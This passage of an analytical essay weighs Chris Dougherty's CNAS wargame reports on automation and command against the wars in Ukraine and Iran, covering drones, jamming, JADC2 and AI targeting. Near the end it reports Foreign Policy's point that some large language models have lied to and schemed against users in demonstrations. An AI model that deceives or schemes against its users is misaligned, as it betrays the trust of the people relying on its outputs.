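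He illustrates the concept with two versions of a short story about a company of American soldiers in Rēzekne, a city in eastern Latvia, in 2030. In the first, Russian jamming disables the company's four drones and its radios as a riot begins, and its commander doesn't know what to do. In the second, the drones fly themselves and coordinate with each other to get their data through. They send only changes to a stored 3D map instead of live video, and these short bursts are very hard to jam. Software bots also imitate the soldiers' normal online activity so that a sudden silence won't alert the Russians.

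Dougherty chose both endings, so the story is not evidence that the concept works, but it does show what he wants automation to do. The drones observe and carry messages, and no machine in the story decides to attack anyone. The company leaves its armed ground robots behind to avoid giving away its trap. Some of its success comes from a crowd of grandmothers banging pots and pans at the rioters, and much of it comes from two years of training with other services and the Latvians.

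### How China and Russia use automation

Dougherty thinks China and Russia want automation for nearly the opposite reason. They expect modern war to be too fast and complicated for ordinary command, so they want to centralize decisions and have machines carry them out quickly and with fewer human errors. Their leaders could then script the opening of a war, much as an American football coach plans the first plays of a game.

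Both countries are also trying to make up for weak personnel. Xi Jinping has complained of "five incapables" among Chinese officers, saying that some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. Dougherty writes that China is investing in AI and autonomous systems partly to overcome these failings. In 2014, Russia opened a national center for directing its forces, and it has been developing automated command systems down to the tactical level. It has also long relied on rehearsed drills to compensate for less training.

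He therefore wants the United States to use technology to extend its advantage in people, whereas its rivals use technology to make up for what their people lack. This contrast is a little too neat, because it compares Chinese and Russian practice with an American ideal. Dougherty admitted to the CNAS panel that US forces had not really practiced mission command during two decades of war. And if AI became good enough to give a mediocre Chinese officer sound advice in a crisis, much of the American advantage would disappear.

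### The risks he names

Dougherty worries most about trust. He assumes that enemies have already broken into US networks and will do more damage in a war, so troops may act on false data or reject accurate data. He wants networks to check each source instead of treating everyone who has gained access as trustworthy. Troops also need to trust one another. A battalion is unlikely to fire based on information from a pilot in another service whom it has never worked with, so he proposes permanent mixed-service units that train together before they deploy.

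In *From Reliability to Fit*, a later Army War College commentary on trust in AI, Pfaff (2026) argues that the military should consider how well people and machines think together under uncertainty, as well as whether a model is reliable.

Dougherty sees deception as both a danger and an opportunity. He wants the United States to feed false information to Chinese and Russian algorithms so that commanders stop trusting them. He also notes that both countries are pursuing systems that may make decisions "with minimal human oversight". He should have connected these points. If nobody is checking a system's decisions, false information might cause it to attack instead of causing commanders to hesitate. False signs of an incoming strike would be especially dangerous where nuclear and conventional forces share a base.

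Loose targeting could also kill more civilians. Some blue teams in his games used drones and ground sensors to roughly locate a group of targets, then covered the area with cheap weapons such as cluster munitions. Dougherty says the military would need rules of engagement to prevent excessive civilian harm. Elsewhere in the report, he urges US forces to make every effort to avoid civilian casualties, partly because the red teams exploited them. In one game, American strikes on air defenses in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic, killed civilians, and the Russian team responded by moving the defenses into more crowded areas, a tactic that makes "good enough" targeting much harder to justify.

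These are all risks of military systems failing, misleading their users or hitting the wrong people. Neither *More than Half the Battle* nor *Confronting Chaos* discusses misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, or the possibility that people could lose control of AI. Dougherty does not appear to have written about either subject elsewhere. At the CNAS panel, Work, not Dougherty, worried about a machine that could launch a nuclear strike automatically.

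### The argument over JADC2

The Pentagon was already trying to rebuild its networks when Dougherty wrote. The Congressional Research Service's *Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2)* (2022) describes the effort, known as JADC2, as a concept for connecting every service's sensors to a single network. Officials argued that a process that took days might have to take minutes or seconds in a future war. Vergun's *DOD Officials Discuss Advancements in Joint All-Domain Command, Control* (2022), the Pentagon's own account, gave the aim as linking "any sensor to any shooter" with help from AI.

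Dougherty thought this was the wrong goal. Connecting everything would be hard in peacetime and nearly impossible under Chinese or Russian attack, and an enemy who got into the network could learn where all the US forces were. He wanted to connect "enough sensors to enough shooters" through a federation of small networks that would keep working locally when long-distance links failed. He saw progress, including promising experiments and broad agreement on the design, but he mainly objected that the requirements still favored constant, high-capacity, long-range connections over resilience. Pursuing both, he warned, could produce an incoherent system or exceed the budget.

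Defenders of JADC2 could reply that it already took account of jamming. C4ISRNET (2022) reported that General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said it would speed up decisions "in a contested environment". The Department of Defense's *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) Strategy* (2022) tells commanders to train with their communications severely damaged or completely disabled, and to rely on mission command when links break. It also devotes one of its five lines of effort to people and organizations, which Dougherty had accused the Pentagon of neglecting.

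On paper, the two sides are closer than Dougherty's criticism suggests. But the same strategy also calls for "universal and continuous information sharing" and global connectivity, and it leaves open his question of whether connectivity or resilience should take priority when the two conflict.

The effort's later record supports his points about organization more than those about engineering. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed it after the Pentagon had added allies and renamed it CJADC2, with a C for "Combined". GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) found that, almost six years after the effort began, the Pentagon still had no framework for guiding its investments or measuring progress. The services were pursuing their own projects largely in isolation, analysts were still copying data by hand between systems, and overly strict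 secrecy rules hindered data sharing. GAO also found that some focused experiments had produced results. The Watch's *Joint force, allies make progress on command and control modernization* (2026) is more favorable, calling the initiative a cornerstone of efforts to help US and allied forces work together.

The Army's part of the work is its Next Generation Command and Control program, which GAO (2026) describes as a mobile system for directing forces spread over vast distances. The Army requested about $3.3 billion for the program for fiscal year 2026 and tentatively plans to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032, but has no detailed schedule, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Even if the Army meets that goal, it will finish about two years after the wars in Dougherty's games.

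## Have real wars borne out his predictions?

Dougherty published *More than Half the Battle* in May 2021, nine months before Russia invaded Ukraine. The wars in Ukraine and Iran have since been a rough test of his ideas. He was mostly wrong about how Russia would open a war but mostly right about jamming and cheap weapons. The evidence so far supports a narrower claim about AI than the one he made.

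### What he has said about Ukraine

Less than four months into the invasion of Ukraine, Dougherty (2022) argued in *Strange Debacle* that most analysts had expected a quick Russian victory because they assumed Russia would follow its own doctrine. Instead, it invaded without a single overall commander and pushed small units forward without support. Analysts had long argued about how good Russia's battalion tactical groups (mixed units of about 800 troops) were, but none expected Russia to fight some of its worst battles without them.

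Dougherty was replying to the historian Phillips Payson O'Brien, who thought analysts had fixated on weapons and doctrine and neglected logistics, leadership and morale. Dougherty said specialists had studied all three for years. Dara Massicot, a Russia expert, had warned during a wargame that poor logistics and command would limit Russia in a war with NATO. Dougherty thought the mistake was to assume that Moscow knew its own limits and would plan a smaller war.

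Dougherty conceded that Western analysts had "clearly overestimated" Russia's forces, and that some Russian failures, such as not winning control of the air, were surprising. He also admitted that analysts had mostly studied a war between Russia and NATO, such as a limited thrust into the Baltic states. His own wargames fit that description, though he doesn't mention them. His 2021 report based its recommendations on the assumption that China and Russia would "faithfully execute their concepts and doctrines".

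Dougherty still defends assuming that the enemy is competent. He argues that overestimating an enemy wastes money, while underestimating one leads to catastrophe. This makes sense for buying aircraft that will serve for decades, but it is weaker advice in a crisis, because a government that expects a friendly country to collapse within days has little reason to send it weapons.

One of his forecasts has held up well. He warned that Russian troops would be harder to beat when defending ground near their own border, and that expelling them from all of Ukraine's pre-2014 territory might be "militarily infeasible". Ukraine's counteroffensive the following year failed to break through.

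He has said little about drones in this war. *Strange Debacle* does not mention them, and his other appearances dealt mainly with different subjects. *Chris Dougherty on Lesson from Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (CNAS, 2022) covered the balance between "bespoke and commodity" weapons and the need for volume. *What the Experts Got Wrong (and Right) About Russian Military Power* (Dougherty, Gentile and colleagues, 2022) covered analysts' errors, and *The Middle of the War* covered cyber and disinformation. CNAS's drone study, *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), is by his colleague Stacie Pettyjohn.

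### Russia's opening attack

In Dougherty's games, Russian teams opened with fast, coordinated attacks on networks, satellites and command posts. They soon moved from jamming particular frequencies to jamming broad bands, because they thought this would hurt US forces more than their own. Dougherty also wrote that Russian theorists expect the first days of a war to decide it.

Russia did try some of this in February 2022. On the morning of the invasion, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on Viasat's KA-SAT satellite network, which Ukraine's military used. The United States, Britain and the European Union later blamed Russia. In her CNAS report, Pettyjohn describes the first five days as a "decapitation strike", an attempt to win by removing the government.

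But Ukraine's leaders stayed in Kyiv and kept control of their forces. Russia also failed to destroy Ukraine's air force on the ground, which Dougherty calls an unforced error. The war went on for years after the opening days that were supposed to decide it.

Dougherty could reply that he was describing a war against NATO in 2030. US forces fighting far from home depend more on satellites than Ukrainians defending their own country do, and Russia might prepare more carefully for a stronger enemy. That is fair, and 2022 does not prove that Russia could never carry out such an attack. But it does expose a weakness in the games, because a red team can write a complicated plan without getting a real army to carry it out. Russia's rehearsed drills are little help to troops whose commanders have not prepared them for the operation. In *Strange Debacle*, he writes that a more sensible Russia would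 have, among other things, told its troops about the plan and trained them realistically for it.

### Jamming, cables and AI guidance

His prediction that jamming would break links between units has held up much better. In the Carnegie Endowment study *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) identifies electronic warfare as a primary defense against drones in Ukraine. Jammers block a drone's GPS signal or cut the radio link to its pilot.

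Some drones avoid radio jamming by using a fiber-optic cable to connect to their pilots. The article *Speed and Risk* (2026) describes a technician in a Ukrainian workshop who pointed to the hollow core of a cable spool and said that his side used the space for electronics, while the Russians filled it with explosives.

AI guidance is another way to counter jamming. A pilot selects a target, and if jamming then cuts the link, the drone continues toward it on its own. The Ukrainian startup The Fourth Law sells guidance modules for about $300 per drone. Steckler cites a March 2025 CSIS report that found AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from roughly 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, although their precision remained low.

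This is close to the bounded autonomy that Dougherty wanted, but more limited than the drones in his Latvian story, which flew themselves and coordinated with one another. According to Steckler, every unmanned system in Ukraine still needs at least one human pilot, and Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. In January 2026, the head of The Fourth Law called the state of drone swarming "overstated." Fiber-optic cable also keeps a person in control of a drone despite jamming, so jamming has not pushed everyone toward autonomy. Dougherty came closest to this idea when he suggested that the Navy learn to lay fiber-optic cable quickly as an alternative to radio.

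The evidence on local control is mixed. Ukraine has cut its approval process for unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks, and units judge the results for themselves. If a system fails, one soldier told Steckler, "we simply stop using it." But hundreds of drones and jammers operate at once along the front, and Ukrainian units sometimes jam each other's signals or shoot down friendly drones, so somebody has to allocate frequencies and airspace. Dougherty's loose operations would let a pilot call an Army rocket battalion directly, but he says much less about how to keep hundreds of such units from interfering with each other.

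### Cheap weapons in large numbers

Dougherty argued that US forces needed many expendable sensors and weapons as well as a few excellent ones. Ukraine has gone further than he proposed. Its annual capacity to make drones grew from about 5,000 in 2022 to a projected 7 million in 2026, according to the Irregular Warfare Center, a Pentagon research center. Steckler estimates that Ukraine uses roughly 9,000 drones a day. Drones cause about 80 percent of casualties in the war, according to a discussion on ChinaTalk with Shashank Joshi, defense editor of The Economist.

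They have also changed how armies hold ground. In a 2026 conversation published by Hvylya, podcast host Ryan Evans contrasted the millions of soldiers who fought over eastern Ukraine in the Second World War with the couple of hundred thousand now on each side of an increasingly robotic front.

Experts disagree about whether this amounts to a revolution. Ukraine's former defense minister, Zagorodnyuk (2026), thinks it does, and says in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* that Ukraine is driving a change in military doctrine. Pettyjohn disagrees, as the title of her CNAS report, *Evolution Not Revolution*, indicates. The report points out that much drone technology is commercial, so new ideas soon spread to the enemy. Russia, for example, quickly copied improvised kamikaze drones. She later told The Cipher Brief, in an *Expert Q&A*, that the scale and success of Ukraine's innovation had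 "surprised everyone".

Fried (2025), however, argues in *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield* that rapid progress in countermeasures casts doubt on drones' long-term dominance. A CSIS volume (2025) includes chapters by Tom Karako and Hannah Freeman on the "enduring role" of fires (artillery, rockets and missiles) and by Clayton Swope on airpower. Ukraine still fires millions of artillery shells a year. The 80 percent figure, which records only what hit the soldiers, doesn't measure how well drones would do without the artillery and mines that restrict where those soldiers can move.

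Dougherty was right about the importance of quantity but expected a different kind of weapon. Players in his games blanketed areas with cluster munitions, whereas a pilot in Ukraine can steer a drone costing less than $1,000 into a single vehicle. Dougherty thought US forces might have to give up precision to get volume, but small piloted drones often provide both.

The Pentagon has struggled to buy such weapons. It launched its Replicator program in 2023 and promised several thousand expendable autonomous systems within two years. Steckler reports that the program had delivered only hundreds of drones by August 2025, and that most were Switchblades costing about $100,000 each. Dougherty had warned that the services would make cheap drones too expensive to lose.

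The war with Iran produced a better example. SpektreWorks, a small company, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 to build LUCAS, an attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed, and US forces were using it in combat less than a year later. But they also used up many expensive weapons. Cadence Barker and Charles Horn of CNAS wrote in September 2026 that six months of war had left US stocks of interceptors and precision weapons "dangerously low". That supports Dougherty's 2022 concern about production.

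### AI in the war on Iran

The US military struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war. AI helped planners combine intelligence, rank targets and assemble groups of aircraft and weapons to attack them, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). Much of this work ran through the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform made by the software company Palantir.

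A US intelligence official quoted in Steckler's account said that image recognition had raised the number of targets the system could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000. Adding Anthropic's Claude, a large language model, raised it to 5,000. The strikes in Iran averaged about 340 a day, so target processing probably no longer limited the campaign. Aircraft, munitions and human approval would all have limited it.

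This is good evidence for Dougherty's claim that AI can speed up military decisions, but weaker evidence on whether it can support the kind of fighting he had in mind. He wanted AI to take work off front-line troops so that they could coordinate with other units when headquarters was cut off. Steckler describes the use of Maven in Iran as centralized decision-making by a combatant command, one of the top US regional headquarters, so AI sped up what Dougherty would call tight operations.

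Faster targeting did not settle the war either. Steckler argues that it has brought neither strategic success nor a change in how America fights, and he compares the number of targets struck to the number of bombs dropped on Vietnam. He also notes that the military was formally investigating a strike on a school in Minab that killed more than 175 children and teachers. He does not attribute the strike to AI, but people who must review many more targets in a day have less time to catch a mistake in each one.

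A test at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada came closer to the staff work that Dougherty wanted to automate. In *The Machine Staff*, Richards and Arrington (2026) report that an AI system took less than a minute to draw up plans rated 97 percent viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes and reached 48 percent. But the vendor had cleaned and organized the data beforehand, and data would not arrive in that condition if an enemy were jamming half the sensors. The trial also lasted only two weeks, and one operator called the output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish.

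The Pentagon has since gone beyond trials, launching Agent Network in June 2026. It continuously scans intelligence and offers commanders options within seconds, while people choose the targets. Richards and Arrington think such tools could make headquarters smaller, easier to disperse and harder for an enemy to find, all of which would help in the war Dougherty describes. They also warn that a small staff may not cope if it loses its network or a key officer. They would use AI to reduce the number of staff who produce information, but keep most of those who coordinate it and answer for it.

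Foreign Policy warns that large language models are open to hacking and manipulation, and that some have lied to and schemed against their users in demonstrations. Dougherty worried about enemies corrupting the data that troops rely on, but he did not consider that the software itself might deceive them.

### The Pentagon's AI strategy and its obstacles

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy directing the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" fighting force. According to the strategy, as quoted by Steckler, becoming one "requires more than integrating AI into existing workflows" and means reinventing how the military operates. Dougherty made a similar argument in War on the Rocks in 2021, writing that new technology had to come with new approaches to command, organization and training.

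Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, doubts that the change will come quickly, noting that the Army took 12 years to replace its fitness test. Using autonomous drones as his main example, he identifies eight kinds of obstacle: technical limits, military culture, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, testing, integration into units, and human oversight.

His best example is the Army's attempt to pair Apache helicopters with Shadow drones. An aviation brigade in Iraq had first paired helicopters with drones in 2006. The brigade's commander, A.T. Ball, said the pairing raised mission success from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. When the Army expanded the idea in 2014, it chose an aging drone that took a long time to launch and could not fly in weather that Apaches could handle. It also expected busy helicopter crews to deal with the drone's technical problems in flight. Some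 units deployed without their Shadows, but the Army kept the program until 2025. As Dougherty had argued, front-line troops who are given more to coordinate will stop using a machine unless it reduces their workload.

Doctrine, trust and training matter too. Replicator supplied drones without new doctrine for using them. During the fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024, a US warship captain postponed an AI software update because of uncertainty about relying on it in combat. The Army's new course on small attack drones lasts three weeks, while soldiers in Ukraine say a pilot needs about three months to become even minimally effective.

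These findings support Dougherty's emphasis on people and organization, though some Pentagon decisions have gone the other way. In May 2025 the Pentagon ordered cuts of nearly 74 percent to the staff of its weapons-testing office, which will make it harder to show troops that they can trust a system. But Steckler also gives great weight to factories, batteries and computer chips, without which even a well-trained unit would have no drones.

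### Why Ukraine and Iran are poor guides to Taiwan

Analysts at AEI, another Washington think tank, say a war between the United States and China would not look like the one in Ukraine, though they warn against dismissing Ukraine's lessons. One reason is geography, since much of the drone evidence comes from short-range weapons used across a land front, while the Taiwan Strait is about 80 miles wide at its narrowest. Small drones could help defend a beach, but ships, submarines, aircraft and long-range missiles would do much more of the fighting at sea.

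China is also a stronger opponent than Russia or Iran. In *Strange Debacle*, Dougherty warned against treating China's military as a paper tiger because Russia's had performed badly. China can build advanced weapons on a far larger scale, and it has tried to fix the weaknesses in its officer corps. But it has not fought a war since 1979, and he called its likely performance a "massive unknowable factor". Its modern equipment might also lead Americans to overestimate it.

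Access to supplies would also differ. Ukraine and Russia both build drones with cheap Chinese parts. China makes more than 80 percent of the world's commercial drones, Steckler reports, and the United States depends on it for batteries and rare earth minerals. The United States could not expect to buy these from China while fighting it.

Iran also could not attack US satellites and networks on the scale that China could, so the AI tools used against it have not faced the conditions that Dougherty's blue teams did. China is reportedly training soldiers to corrupt enemy data, exploit weaknesses in algorithms and strike data storage infrastructure, which the red teams in his games did not attack.

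Ukraine has had years to adapt. Its senior leaders at first resisted small attack drones and fiber-optic ones, then changed course under pressure from the front. Steckler expects a major war with China to remove many of the obstacles to adapting in the US too, but says it might then be too late to build the factories and retrain the force. In the kind of war Dougherty fears most, China would try to take Taiwan before US forces had time to learn.
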